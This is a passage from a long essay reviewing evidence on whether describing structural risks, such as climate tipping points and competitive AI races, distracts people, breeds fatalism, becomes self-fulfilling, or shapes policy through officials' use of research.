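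Their second complaint resembles Wildavsky's. They ask what governments and other bodies would do if, and only if, they knew a tipping point was imminent. For most of the proposed tipping points, the only available actions are faster emission cuts, which are already necessary, and emergency geoengineering, meaning large-scale intervention in the climate or the ice. The risk of a coastal flood is much easier to act on, because it gives a city an immediate reason to build defences.

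The evidence for confusion is better than the evidence for distraction. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that many participants in climate negotiations mixed up tipping points with politically agreed targets such as 1.5 °C. On distraction, a British survey found that people doubted society's ability to respond to tipping points more than its ability to respond to climate change in general. But in an experiment, people given a tipping-point account of warming and people given a linear one did not differ significantly in whether they thought a response could work. Kopp and colleagues present several of their claims about harm as hypotheses for others to test.

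Supporters of the term "tipping point" see a practical use for it. In 2007 Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, two climate scientists who helped to establish the term, argued that governments could rule out any climate strategy that clearly failed to avert the risk of reaching a tipping point. Defenders add that societies have tipping points too, so a small push might set off a rapid shift to electric vehicles, for example. The term is still used despite the criticism, including in the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, which Lenton led.

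Kopp acknowledged in the environmental magazine Grist that the emphasis might have made sense 20 years earlier, when the effects of climate change were less obvious. If so, a name can help alert people to a risk but become a poor guide once they are aware of it. Researchers who have built careers and projects around the name may be slow to notice the change.

### Whether small gestures use up effort

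People who sign a statement about a danger, or repeat its name, may feel that they have done their part. Psychologists have found that some small acts of support reduce later effort and others don't.

In a classic experiment, a small request made people more likely, not less, to agree to a larger one later. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, asked Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, someone else asked them to put a large, ugly sign on the same subject on their front lawns. About three-quarters agreed, compared with fewer than one in five of those who had not been asked for anything before. Asking people first to sign a petition on an unrelated subject still raised agreement to nearly half.

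A later study, *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014), found that people who gave a cause token support in private helped more afterwards than people who did so in public. The public supporters did little more than people who had made no gesture, perhaps because they had already satisfied their wish to look good. This was a missed chance to gain more help, but it is not evidence that the gesture replaced real help.

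The best evidence of replacement comes from research on attitudes to policy. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when people were told how little the default would achieve. The researchers concluded that a weak measure can give people false hope of a cheap solution. A paper whose writers admit they have no remedy offers little such hope. An official declaration or a new institute might offer more, especially if its founders exaggerate what it can do.

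### Whether one fear displaces another

The charge of distraction has been particularly common in arguments about AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers.

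Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the study, everyone then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

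The existential headlines worked as intended, raising the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If those worries had displaced others, ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation should have fallen. They mostly didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
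|---|---|---|
| Capability, Study 1 (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, Study 3 (1–5 scale) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, Study 2 (1–10 scale) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, Study 3 (1–10 scale) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, Study 2 (1–10 scale) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, Study 3 (1–10 scale) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment makes the test stricter to allow for the many hypotheses the team registered in advance. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 looks like displacement. It narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's unadjusted result implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one.

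This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that reading about one danger makes people care less about another. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the common claim of distraction as false. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. Rating scales let people report more worry about everything at once, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose. The headlines also concerned existential threats in general. An account of how competition leads companies to neglect safety might raise concern about present harms, since the same pressures help to cause them.

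A newer review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers it an open question whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

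A message can also fail to win support without lowering anyone's concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, a campaign that spends its budget on extinction misses out on support that a different message would have won. This can be true even though Hoes and Gilardi's participants remained as worried as before about present harms.

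### Telling substitution from coincidence

Description and inaction often occur together, but that is weak evidence that one replaces the other. Inaction can lead to more description, because researchers keep documenting a danger when governments do nothing about it. Both may also have a common cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment in AI, which then distracted people from present harms. It suggests a simpler sequence, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rush that followed made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk caused the hype, critics would still have to show that the hype reduced work on present harms.

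Counting papers or grants can mislead. Suppose funders support ten projects on a risk, five that describe it and five that develop remedies. A name for the risk catches on, and three years later they support twelve that describe it and six that develop remedies. The share of projects developing remedies has fallen from half to a third, but their number has risen by one. To show that description had taken the place of remedies, a critic would need evidence that funders would have supported more than six remedy projects if the name had never spread.

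Researchers could collect some of that evidence now. A funder with more good proposals than money could choose among them by lottery, and researchers could then see whether those who won descriptive grants later did less work on remedies than those who lost. For public attention, they could use the coin-flip experiments by King and colleagues, which increased discussion of one policy area, to check whether discussion of the others fell. For officials, they could check how committee calendars and staff assignments changed after a report appeared, and compare that with the change for similar risks that had no such report.

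What writers would otherwise have done matters as much as any of these counts. A philosopher who stops writing about racing dynamics may turn to the philosophy of language instead of drafting safety rules. Description displaces the most action when the writer could do either job, as with an economist who understands the trap and also knows how to design a charge.

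## Whether bleak descriptions make people give up or behave worse

A more serious objection than wasted time is that an accurate account of a trap can leave people worse off than if nobody had published it. A herder who learns why all ten herders overgraze may decide that nothing can save the pasture and stop going to village meetings. This is fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. Another herder may read the same account, conclude that the neighbours are about to add animals, and buy a cow before they do. For that herder, the account is a self-fulfilling description, one that makes people behave more as described.

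Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, so a lot of evidence bears on whether bleak descriptions make people give up, though most of it is about health. There is less research on whether bleak descriptions of how people behave are self-fulfilling, and much of it comes from studies of economics students.

### Danger control and fear control

The best-known theory of how a warning could make people give up is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or unlikely, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they then form efficacy beliefs, which are judgments about whether the recommended response would work and whether they can carry it out.

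In what Witte called danger control, people with strong efficacy beliefs try to deal with the danger, for instance by getting a vaccine. In fear control, people with weak efficacy beliefs see no way to reduce the danger, so they reduce their fear instead by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or turning against whoever raised it. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* traces this distinction to an earlier parallel process model, which Witte extended.

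If the model is right, accounts of structural risk are unusually likely to produce fear control, because they explain why individual effort achieves so little. A herder who holds back alone barely protects the grass and ends up poorer, so readers who understand this should lose confidence in holding back alone. They may gain confidence in a grazing charge, but they also have to believe that the council would pass it and that they could help persuade the council. Readers of a tetanus warning have to believe much less, because the vaccine protects whoever gets it, whatever their neighbours do.

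*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme et al., 2025) notes the same difficulty with climate change, where people who worry may still do nothing because they think their own contribution is insignificant. One suggested answer is to show them what many small changes add up to. That would reassure a herder only if the other herders were likely to change too.

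Structural accounts aren't always more discouraging than individual ones, though. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite research in which presenting climate change as a problem for individuals left people feeling helpless and worried about free riders. Someone who has felt guilty about flying for years may be relieved to read about carbon taxes.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. The average effect was 0.43 for messages that also assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 for messages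 without that assurance.

The average of 0.21 supports a weak version of Witte's idea, that a warning without an efficacy statement does less good than one with it, rather than a strong version, that such a warning does harm. Highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, so adding more fear didn't backfire either. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably made matters worse.

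However, the averages combine very different results. In one experiment on smoking, a more threatening message had no effect on intentions (−0.01) when paired with weak assurances about efficacy, but a large effect (0.81) when the assurances were strong. This is close to what Witte's model predicts.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked separately at the two kinds of efficacy statement. They used 158 comparisons and counted only intentions and behaviour, leaving out attitudes. The average effects of the frightening messages, in standard deviations, were:

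| Content of the message | Whether the response works | Whether people can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Nothing on the subject | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Doubt | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Assuring people that the response works made a statistically reliable difference, but telling them that they could carry it out had no detectable added effect. The second finding is less certain because only one experiment in the collection varied the two kinds of statement independently.

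The 17 comparisons in which a message cast doubt on the response are the most similar to a bleak structural account, and even in these the average effect was positive. The similarity is limited, though. One of the messages warned that people could catch HIV even while using a condom, but using one was still the sensible choice. A reader told about a race in which no company can risk slowing down may not see anything sensible to do.

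Most of the messages were about health. For environmental and social topics, Bigsby and Albarracín put the average effect at 0.06, while Tannenbaum and colleagues had put it at 0.24. The earlier figure included attitudes, which usually change more easily than behaviour. Both figures rest on few studies (11 comparisons and 13 samples). Neither suggests harm, but an effect of 0.06 would be hard to notice in practice.

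Gerjo Kok and colleagues think fear appeals work only in very rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. In an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Some fields also have little evidence on how fear appeals affect behaviour. Only one of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* measured behaviour, and the frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

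Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both of the large reviews, advised against using fear on its own. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she recommended more elaborate strategies, such as training people in the skills they would need. This advice is harder to follow when reducing a risk depends on an international treaty rather than on individual skills.

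### Gloom in 63 countries

The climate experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues is more relevant to structural risk than a warning about tetanus, because none of its participants could stop climate change alone. The material designed to provoke negative emotion presented facts about climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. It increased willingness to share climate information by 12.1 percent (94 percent credible range 9.8 to 14.6) but appeared to reduce tree planting.

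Participants could plant up to eight trees, one for each page of 60 numbers they completed. On each page, they had to pick out the numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. On average, they completed 5.2 pages. Three other interventions also seemed to lower the number of pages completed: one that made climate change feel closer, one that asked participants to write to a child who would read the letter as an adult, and one that appealed to people to work together.

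Helplessness is one possible explanation. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of consequences may have made planting a few trees seem pointless. But the appeal to work together did not dwell on consequences, and it reduced planting too. The time these interventions took was probably also a factor, but adjusting for it did not remove all of the negative effects. In addition, about half of all participants completed all eight pages and could not have done more, so an intervention could lower the average more easily than raise it.

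Another possibility is that people who had agreed to share information felt they had done enough. The data give this little support, because in every group the people willing to share also planted more trees. But enthusiastic people may be more likely to do both, so the correlation doesn't rule out this explanation.

For a structural risk, support for policy probably matters more than tree planting. The gloomy material seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people who began with low to moderate belief in climate change, even though it made sceptics more willing to share information.

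### Fatalism about climate and AI

More recent research mostly shows that fatalism exists, without establishing what causes it. *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels* classed 29 percent of user responses on climate in Spanish-language digital media as catastrophic thinking or fatalism, but people who already feel hopeless may be more likely to post. *From eco-consciousness to apathy* catalogued how college students manage their feelings about climate change. It includes "Doom" among the patterns and warns that despair can hinder action.

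One newer experiment is weaker evidence that gloomy headlines do harm than it first seems. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O’Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed that mixed extreme climate headlines with ordinary ones. About half of them had first watched a video about emotional manipulation in the news. Participants then rated how manipulative the climate headlines were on a seven-point scale. Those who rated the extreme headlines one point higher had, on average, intentions to act that were 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. O’Boyle and colleagues conclude that communicators should reconsider using such messages to mobilise people.

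The study only weakly supports this advice. Every participant saw the extreme headlines, so there is no comparison with people who saw none. People who already cared little about the climate may also have been quicker to call the headlines manipulative. The video offers a better test. It raised the manipulation ratings by 0.94 points, which should have lowered intentions by about 0.12 if seeing the headlines as manipulative reduced intentions. Yet average intentions were 0.04 higher among those who watched it. The video may have raised intentions in some other way, but seeing the headlines as manipulative does not appear to have lowered intentions.

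*Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* deals more directly with structure. It followed a panel of citizens who deliberated about how to reach net zero emissions, and some of them became more pessimistic about getting there. The paper suggests that they had worked out, or at least sensed, a tension that makes governments both promise action and hold back from it, but acknowledges that it has no direct evidence for this. If this explanation is right, better understanding made these people less hopeful, though possibly also more accurate.

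There is even less evidence about AI. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, in which 2,440 American adults read forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or a universal basic income. So the forecasts didn't seem to make people give up or spur them to act.

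A forecast that AI will arrive soon is different from a claim that nobody can influence how it develops. No published experiments seem to isolate the effect of the second claim, so both those who call the Moloch metaphor defeatist and those who defend it are guessing about its effect on readers. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same account of competition between AI companies. Half would also read that nobody can stop the race, and the other half would read about a rule that slowed a similar one. Researchers could then ask everyone to write to a legislator and compare how many letters each group writes.

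### Forecasts that make themselves true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his example, customers hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. Some panic and withdraw their money, which makes it sensible for the others to do the same, and the bank fails.

The same could happen to the ten firms from the earlier example, where a firm gains by holding back if at least six of the other nine do too. Suppose each firm thinks any given rival has a 70 percent chance of holding back. Each then expects 6.3 rivals to hold back, and all ten do. Then a widely read article wrongly calls the race unstoppable, and each firm lowers its estimate to 60 percent. Each now expects only 5.4 rivals to hold back, so all ten race, which makes the article's claim true and leaves each firm with 6 instead of 9.

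The article would do no such damage in the other industry, where racing always pays better, because the firms there were going to race anyway. So publicity can do both the most harm and the most good among people who would cooperate if they expected others to. The article could also have explained the payoffs correctly without forecasting a race. It could have said that each firm in the first industry will race if it expects the rest to, which is true. The forecast that each firm will race became true only once people believed it.

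*Economics Language and Assumptions* (Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton, 2005) argued that theories of self-interest can come true in a similar way. Managers who believe that workers shirk may introduce close monitoring and pay only for measured output. The workers then lose any reason to do more than the measurements require, and the managers feel vindicated. The theory can also change norms, so that people feel foolish for acting generously. It can supply a vocabulary that brings "free riding" to mind more readily than "fairness", and even the name of a laboratory game can alter how people play it.

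*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a field experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently began to see lateness as something they could buy, and no longer thought of punctuality as a courtesy. A village that responds to the pasture arithmetic by charging herders very little could make the same mistake.

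Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss replied in 2009 that reality limits how far believing a false theory can make it true. Managers can treat people as selfish, but if most people aren't, firms that trust their workers should eventually do better. Their reply is fair when people can observe the results and change course. It is less reassuring about an arms race, where a country that trusts its rival may be unable to recover if that trust is misplaced.

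### Do economics students learn to defect?

Economics students hear more about collective action problems than almost anyone, so comparing them with other students is a rough test of whether learning about these traps makes people behave worse. For *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. The game is a two-person version of the pasture, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Economics majors defected 60.4 percent of the time and other students 38.8 percent.

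Another explanation is that less cooperative people choose economics. John Carter and Michael Irons found in 1991 that economics students already bargained more selfishly at the start of their studies, before their courses could have had much effect. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier later used records from the University of Zurich, which asked students every semester to donate to two funds for students in need. They attributed the lower giving they found to the kind of people who chose the subject, and found no sign that the training reduced giving.

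Frank and colleagues had tried to deal with this by asking students at the beginning and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope of cash or point out a billing error in their favour. Answers became more cynical in an economics class taught by a game theorist than in an astronomy class. But the questions were hypothetical. When Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen (1996) dropped real envelopes of cash in classrooms, people in economics classes returned 56 percent of them, compared with 31 percent in other classes.

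More careful comparisons have had mixed results. Daniele Girardi and colleagues, in *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?*, followed students through four intermediate microeconomics courses and found no discernible effect on how selfish they were or how selfish they expected others to be. John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee (2018), in *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus*, randomly assigned people to a brief economics lesson that included the assumption of self-interest. The lesson made them play more selfishly in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

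These results are compatible if the effect is real but short-lived, or if people apply a lesson they have just had because they think the experimenter wants them to. Overall, the evidence suggests that knowing about collective action problems doesn't make people lastingly selfish. Still, the effect of the brief lesson is a reason to be careful about when to explain these problems. Explaining to ten herders why each of them gains by adding an animal, and then sending them home to decide, may lead to a worse result than explaining it just before they vote on a charge.

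### Talk of an AI race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. If officials believe that the winner will dominate everyone else, they can more easily justify cutting corners on safety, and talking to rivals starts to look naive. Rivals who hear this rhetoric have reason to speed up, and their doing so seems to confirm it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI as something countries could develop together for common benefit.

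Around 1960, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was actually ahead, and its officials knew this by late 1961, but the American build-up continued. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl used this case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 to caution against new claims of arms races. The case only partly supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. A false belief in a race helped start the build-up, but correcting the belief didn't end it, so other interests must have been at work too.

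The language of an AI race has spread since 2018. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AI with general human-level abilities, and in July 2025 the White House called its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence China was pursuing an all-out race to superintelligence, and that American policy risked provoking one.

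That is strong evidence that people adopted the words, but weak evidence that the words caused the competition, because companies had plenty of commercial reasons to compete anyway. However, in the laboratory study of an idealised AI race mentioned earlier, participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If real developers behave similarly, telling them that a rival is ahead could make them less careful, whether or not it is true. For better evidence, researchers could search the records of particular decisions for cases in which a company or government shortened a safety test because of a report about a rival, and then check whether the report was accurate.

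Warnings about racing can also backfire because critics and enthusiasts both use the word "race". A researcher may write that competition is eroding safety in order to encourage restraint, but a minister may remember only that there is a race and that the country could lose it.

### What an author can change

The best-supported improvement is to name a response and explain why it would work. In Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons, messages that did so had about twice the effect of messages that did neither. The response to a structural risk is usually something an institution does, so the explanation has to cover how the institution would get others to comply. Readers can argue for a specific proposal, such as "The council could charge 9 for each extra animal and count the herd in spring." "We must all graze responsibly" is weaker because the arithmetic has already shown that a herder's restraint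 is futile.

Examples of success seem to help too, though less decisively. One intervention in the 63-country experiment described how people had acted together to protect the ozone layer and how local protests had helped bring about a network of electric-car chargers in the American Midwest. It raised support for climate policy among people with moderate or strong belief in climate change and strengthened belief among some who had doubted it, but it did not increase tree planting.

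Another intervention in the same experiment corrected people who underestimated how many of their compatriots saw climate change as an emergency. It had no effect on beliefs, policy support or willingness to share information, which is less than the argument about common knowledge might lead one to expect. But a firm's expected payoff changes if it learns that the nine other firms are worried, not if it learns that strangers are.

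Authors who know of no remedy, such as Kulveit and colleagues, can't honestly add a hopeful ending. They could still identify a measure that would slow the process, or a comparable trap that people have escaped. If they can't do either, they can at least leave out the prediction that everyone will carry on as before. That prediction doesn't help explain the incentives, and it is the part of the description most likely to come true because people believed it.

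## Whether research concepts and new names lead to policy

Even if an account of a structural risk discourages nobody, it may have no effect because it never reaches anyone who makes decisions. In the 1960s Carol Weiss, the American sociologist who emphasised conceptual use, evaluated a programme in the US government's War on Poverty at the government's request. Dale recounts in *In Conversation* (2003) that she delivered three volumes and heard nothing back.

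Weiss's later work is the main evidence that an idea can influence officials even when it comes without a remedy. It also illustrates how hard such influence is to demonstrate.

### What officials told Weiss

In the 1970s Weiss and two colleagues at Columbia University interviewed 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies. They asked whether the officials consciously used social science research in reaching decisions on the job, and in what ways. Weiss, in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), sorted the answers into five groups:

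| Answer | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Never | 11% |
| Not consciously | 22% |
| Yes, but without describing how | 10% |
| Yes, in general ways | 50% |
| Yes, in a specific way | 7% |

The 7 percent described instrumental use. For example, one federal official said the agency had changed which services it emphasised because data showed that most alcoholics could be outpatients. The 50 percent talked about keeping up with their field, judging where needs were greatest or understanding a problem better, and much of this was conceptual use. One psychiatrist remembered a *Science* article about diagnostic labels, which mattered because a label is not always good for the patient.

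In a 1977 article, Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". She called this kind of influence "enlightenment" and the slow process behind it "knowledge creep", in which findings mix with news, experience and conversation until officials can no longer say where an idea came from.

Weiss added that many policies never have a moment of decision at which research could be useful. Suppose someone from a local programme calls a federal agency to ask what to do about too many applicants, and a staff member improvises an answer. People from three more cities call with similar questions and get the same advice, which soon becomes the policy. The staff member gave that advice without looking up a study, drawing on a general understanding of the problem that research may have shaped years before.

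If Weiss is right, people who describe a risk without proposing a remedy are supplying what officials most often take from research. But her interviews support this less directly than they seem to, because many of the "general" uses involved evaluations of which treatments worked, so that research did come with a remedy. The officials were also describing their own habits to researchers. Weiss and her colleagues at first distrusted such positive answers, but came to believe them because they were detailed. When asked to name a useful study, 72 percent of the officials did so, but only 39 percent could give a full reference, and some took a title from the bookshelf.

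The spread of research ideas among officials, known as "enlightenment", does not always make them better informed. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes Weiss's warning that many of the ideas that spread this way are oversimplified or wrong, and that the process can amount to "endarkenment".

### Which ideas get through

Weiss thought officials might take five or ten years, or longer, to respond to consistent evidence. One of her later studies shows how hard it is to tell what they are responding to. DARE was a popular American programme in which police officers visited schools to teach children to refuse drugs. Randomised evaluations found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Weiss interviewed officials in 16 school districts about eight years after the first such evidence appeared. Many districts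 had by then cut back or dropped the programme, according to *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes from a guest lecture by Weiss. She saw this as enlightenment finally leading to change, but acknowledged that teenage drug use had also stopped being a crisis. Some districts kept DARE because they liked children to know a police officer, a benefit the evaluations hadn't measured.

Her work is also mixed on whether officials welcome disturbing ideas. In the mental health study, she gave officials two-page summaries of research and asked how likely they would be to rely on the findings. To her surprise, they rated studies that challenged their agency's policy as more useful. Yet *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) quotes her view that ideas are most likely to play a part when they disturb "few social arrangements and institutional interests". Both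 could be true, because the officials, according to the lecture notes, found the challenging studies useful for thinking, not for immediate action. This is not very encouraging for structural risks, because their remedies usually upset somebody's interests.

Daviter suggests that descriptions of a problem can also change policy through conflict between organisations. Every description implies who should handle the problem, so organisations that compete for authority over an issue have a reason to promote rival descriptions. When one description wins, policy can change quickly. For example, if a country treats competition between AI companies as a matter of industrial growth, the economics ministry will probably handle it, but a safety regulator could use the term "structural risk" to claim a role. On this account, a new name could have a large effect by changing which official is in charge,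 even if no official changes their mind.

### The trouble with measuring conceptual use

To count instrumental use, a researcher can look for a study, a decision and a link between them, but conceptual use may leave none of these. According to the National Research Council's report, the categories also blur into each other, and officials probably can't separate them. Instrumental use is uncommon in some places. According to the same report, evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2 percent of non-military discretionary spending in the 2011 US budget, though that figure covers only programmes clearly shown to work.

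A more recent study counted uses of research in public documents instead of asking officials to remember them. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* describes an analysis of 786 bills, hearings and floor debates about childhood obesity in the US Congress from 2000 to 2014, along with interviews with 12 congressional staff. The researchers found 6,684 uses of research evidence. They classed 68 percent as conceptual, 13 percent as instrumental and 12 percent as tactical. A use was tactical if politicians used research to justify a position they already held.

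This seems to confirm Weiss, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers told the categories apart. They inferred conceptual use when a speaker gave the evidence before the conclusion, and suspected tactical use when the conclusion came first. A speechwriter could therefore change a passage's category by reordering two sentences.

The result depends even more on how conceptual use is defined. The researchers counted attempts to change other people's understanding as conceptual use, and 73 percent of the conceptual cases involved an attempt to persuade other policymakers. If all of those attempts were really tactical, the conceptual share of all cases would fall from 68 percent to about 18 percent. That assumption is extreme, since people can sincerely try to persuade others of something they have just learned. The definition also helps to explain why Weiss, according to her lecture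 notes, thought enlightenment was much less common in legislatures than in government agencies. Legislators read very little and mostly used research to support what they already thought.

Interviews with 123 state legislators, described in the William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use*, suggest that existing theories leave out contributions of research that politicians value. Research may therefore have more influence than researchers have counted, though it may also have less.

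A randomized experiment could measure conceptual use better, because officials would not have to remember where an idea came from. Researchers would ask officials what they would do about a problem and whom they hold responsible for it, give a randomly chosen half of them a description of the problem, and ask everyone again a year later.

### Forty-five minutes in Brasília

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised test of whether research findings that come with a remedy lead to policy. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which trains and represents local governments. In late 2016 the confederation held a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. Of the 1,818 mayors due to attend, the team randomly chose 881 and invited them to an extra session on raising local tax revenue.

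In a 45-minute session, a local instructor described letters that remind people to pay their taxes, showed a template and presented the results of several experiments. The main estimate was that such letters raised tax compliance by 12 percent. The instructor also explained which details helped, such as stating the deadline, mentioning fines and pointing out that most people pay on time. Each mayor left with a printed summary.

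Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached 81 percent of them. In the control group, 31.7 percent were using tax reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, or about a third, but with a standard error of 5.3, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The estimate takes the difference between everyone invited and everyone not invited, which was roughly four points, and adjusts it for attendance, so it isn't distorted by keener mayors choosing to come.

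The session also made beliefs about the letters more accurate, even among tax officials who had not attended. It had no effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, which suggests that mayors had not just become more interested in taxes generally. A brief presentation therefore seems to have changed some governments' practices within two years, which is much faster than knowledge creep.

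The experiment doesn't show that a remedy is necessary, or how much it adds to a description of the problem, because no group of mayors heard only about the problem of unpaid taxes. It also can't show how much the evidence added, because, as Hjort and colleagues acknowledge, a simple recommendation to send letters might have worked as well. A better test for this question would give some mayors an explanation of why people don't pay, others the letter template, and a third group both.

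Tax reminders are also very different from measures against structural risks. They cost little and offend few people, and a mayor can send them without waiting for neighbouring towns. A mayor who learned that towns were competing to offer companies lower taxes would have much less freedom to act alone.

A second experiment in the same paper gives some support to the idea that knowledge creates demand for remedies. In it, 764 officials could spend lottery tickets on the results of studies of early childhood programmes, and on average they were willing to give up tickets worth about 36 dollars. Officials who became more optimistic about such programmes because of the results were then willing to pay more for practical advice on running one. So evidence that a type of programme works can lead officials to look for instructions, though here too they already knew about that type of programme.

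Even a tested remedy often goes unused. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that American city departments had run between 2015 and 2019, mostly of small changes to letters and emails. The cities later adopted 27 percent of the changes. They adopted 30 percent of those with a clear benefit and 25 percent of those that had no effect or did harm, a difference that could be due to chance. Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the communication. Cities adopted 67 percent of the changes to existing communications, but only 12 percent of the new communications.

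DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia, since a revised letter goes out with the next mailing but somebody has to start sending a new one. Inertia probably matters even more for structural risks, because their remedies often require a new institution. A proposal attached to an existing law or agency may therefore get further than a better one that needs a new body to run it.

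### How "sexual harassment" reached the Supreme Court

The phrase "sexual harassment" is one of the clearest cases of a new name that preceded a change in the law. Carmita Wood, an administrative assistant at Cornell University, resigned after her supervisor's unwanted touching had made her ill and the university had refused her a transfer. She then failed to get unemployment benefits because her reasons for leaving counted as "personal".

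The journalist Erin Blakemore recounts that Wood took her story to Lin Farley, whom Cornell had hired in 1974 to teach a class on women and work. While they and other women were preparing a public meeting in 1975, they settled on the term "sexual harassment" for what had happened to Wood. Vice credits Farley with the phrase, but Time credits the group. At the meeting, secretaries, waitresses and factory workers described similar experiences.

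Farley used the term that year at a public hearing in New York City run by Eleanor Holmes Norton, the head of the city's human rights commission. The *New York Times* soon covered the subject. In 1977 Norton became chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. According to Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment*, a page from a British history project, Norton was responsible for the EEOC's 1980 guidelines, which treated sexual harassment as a violation of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1986 the Supreme Court agreed that sexual harassment violated the Act.

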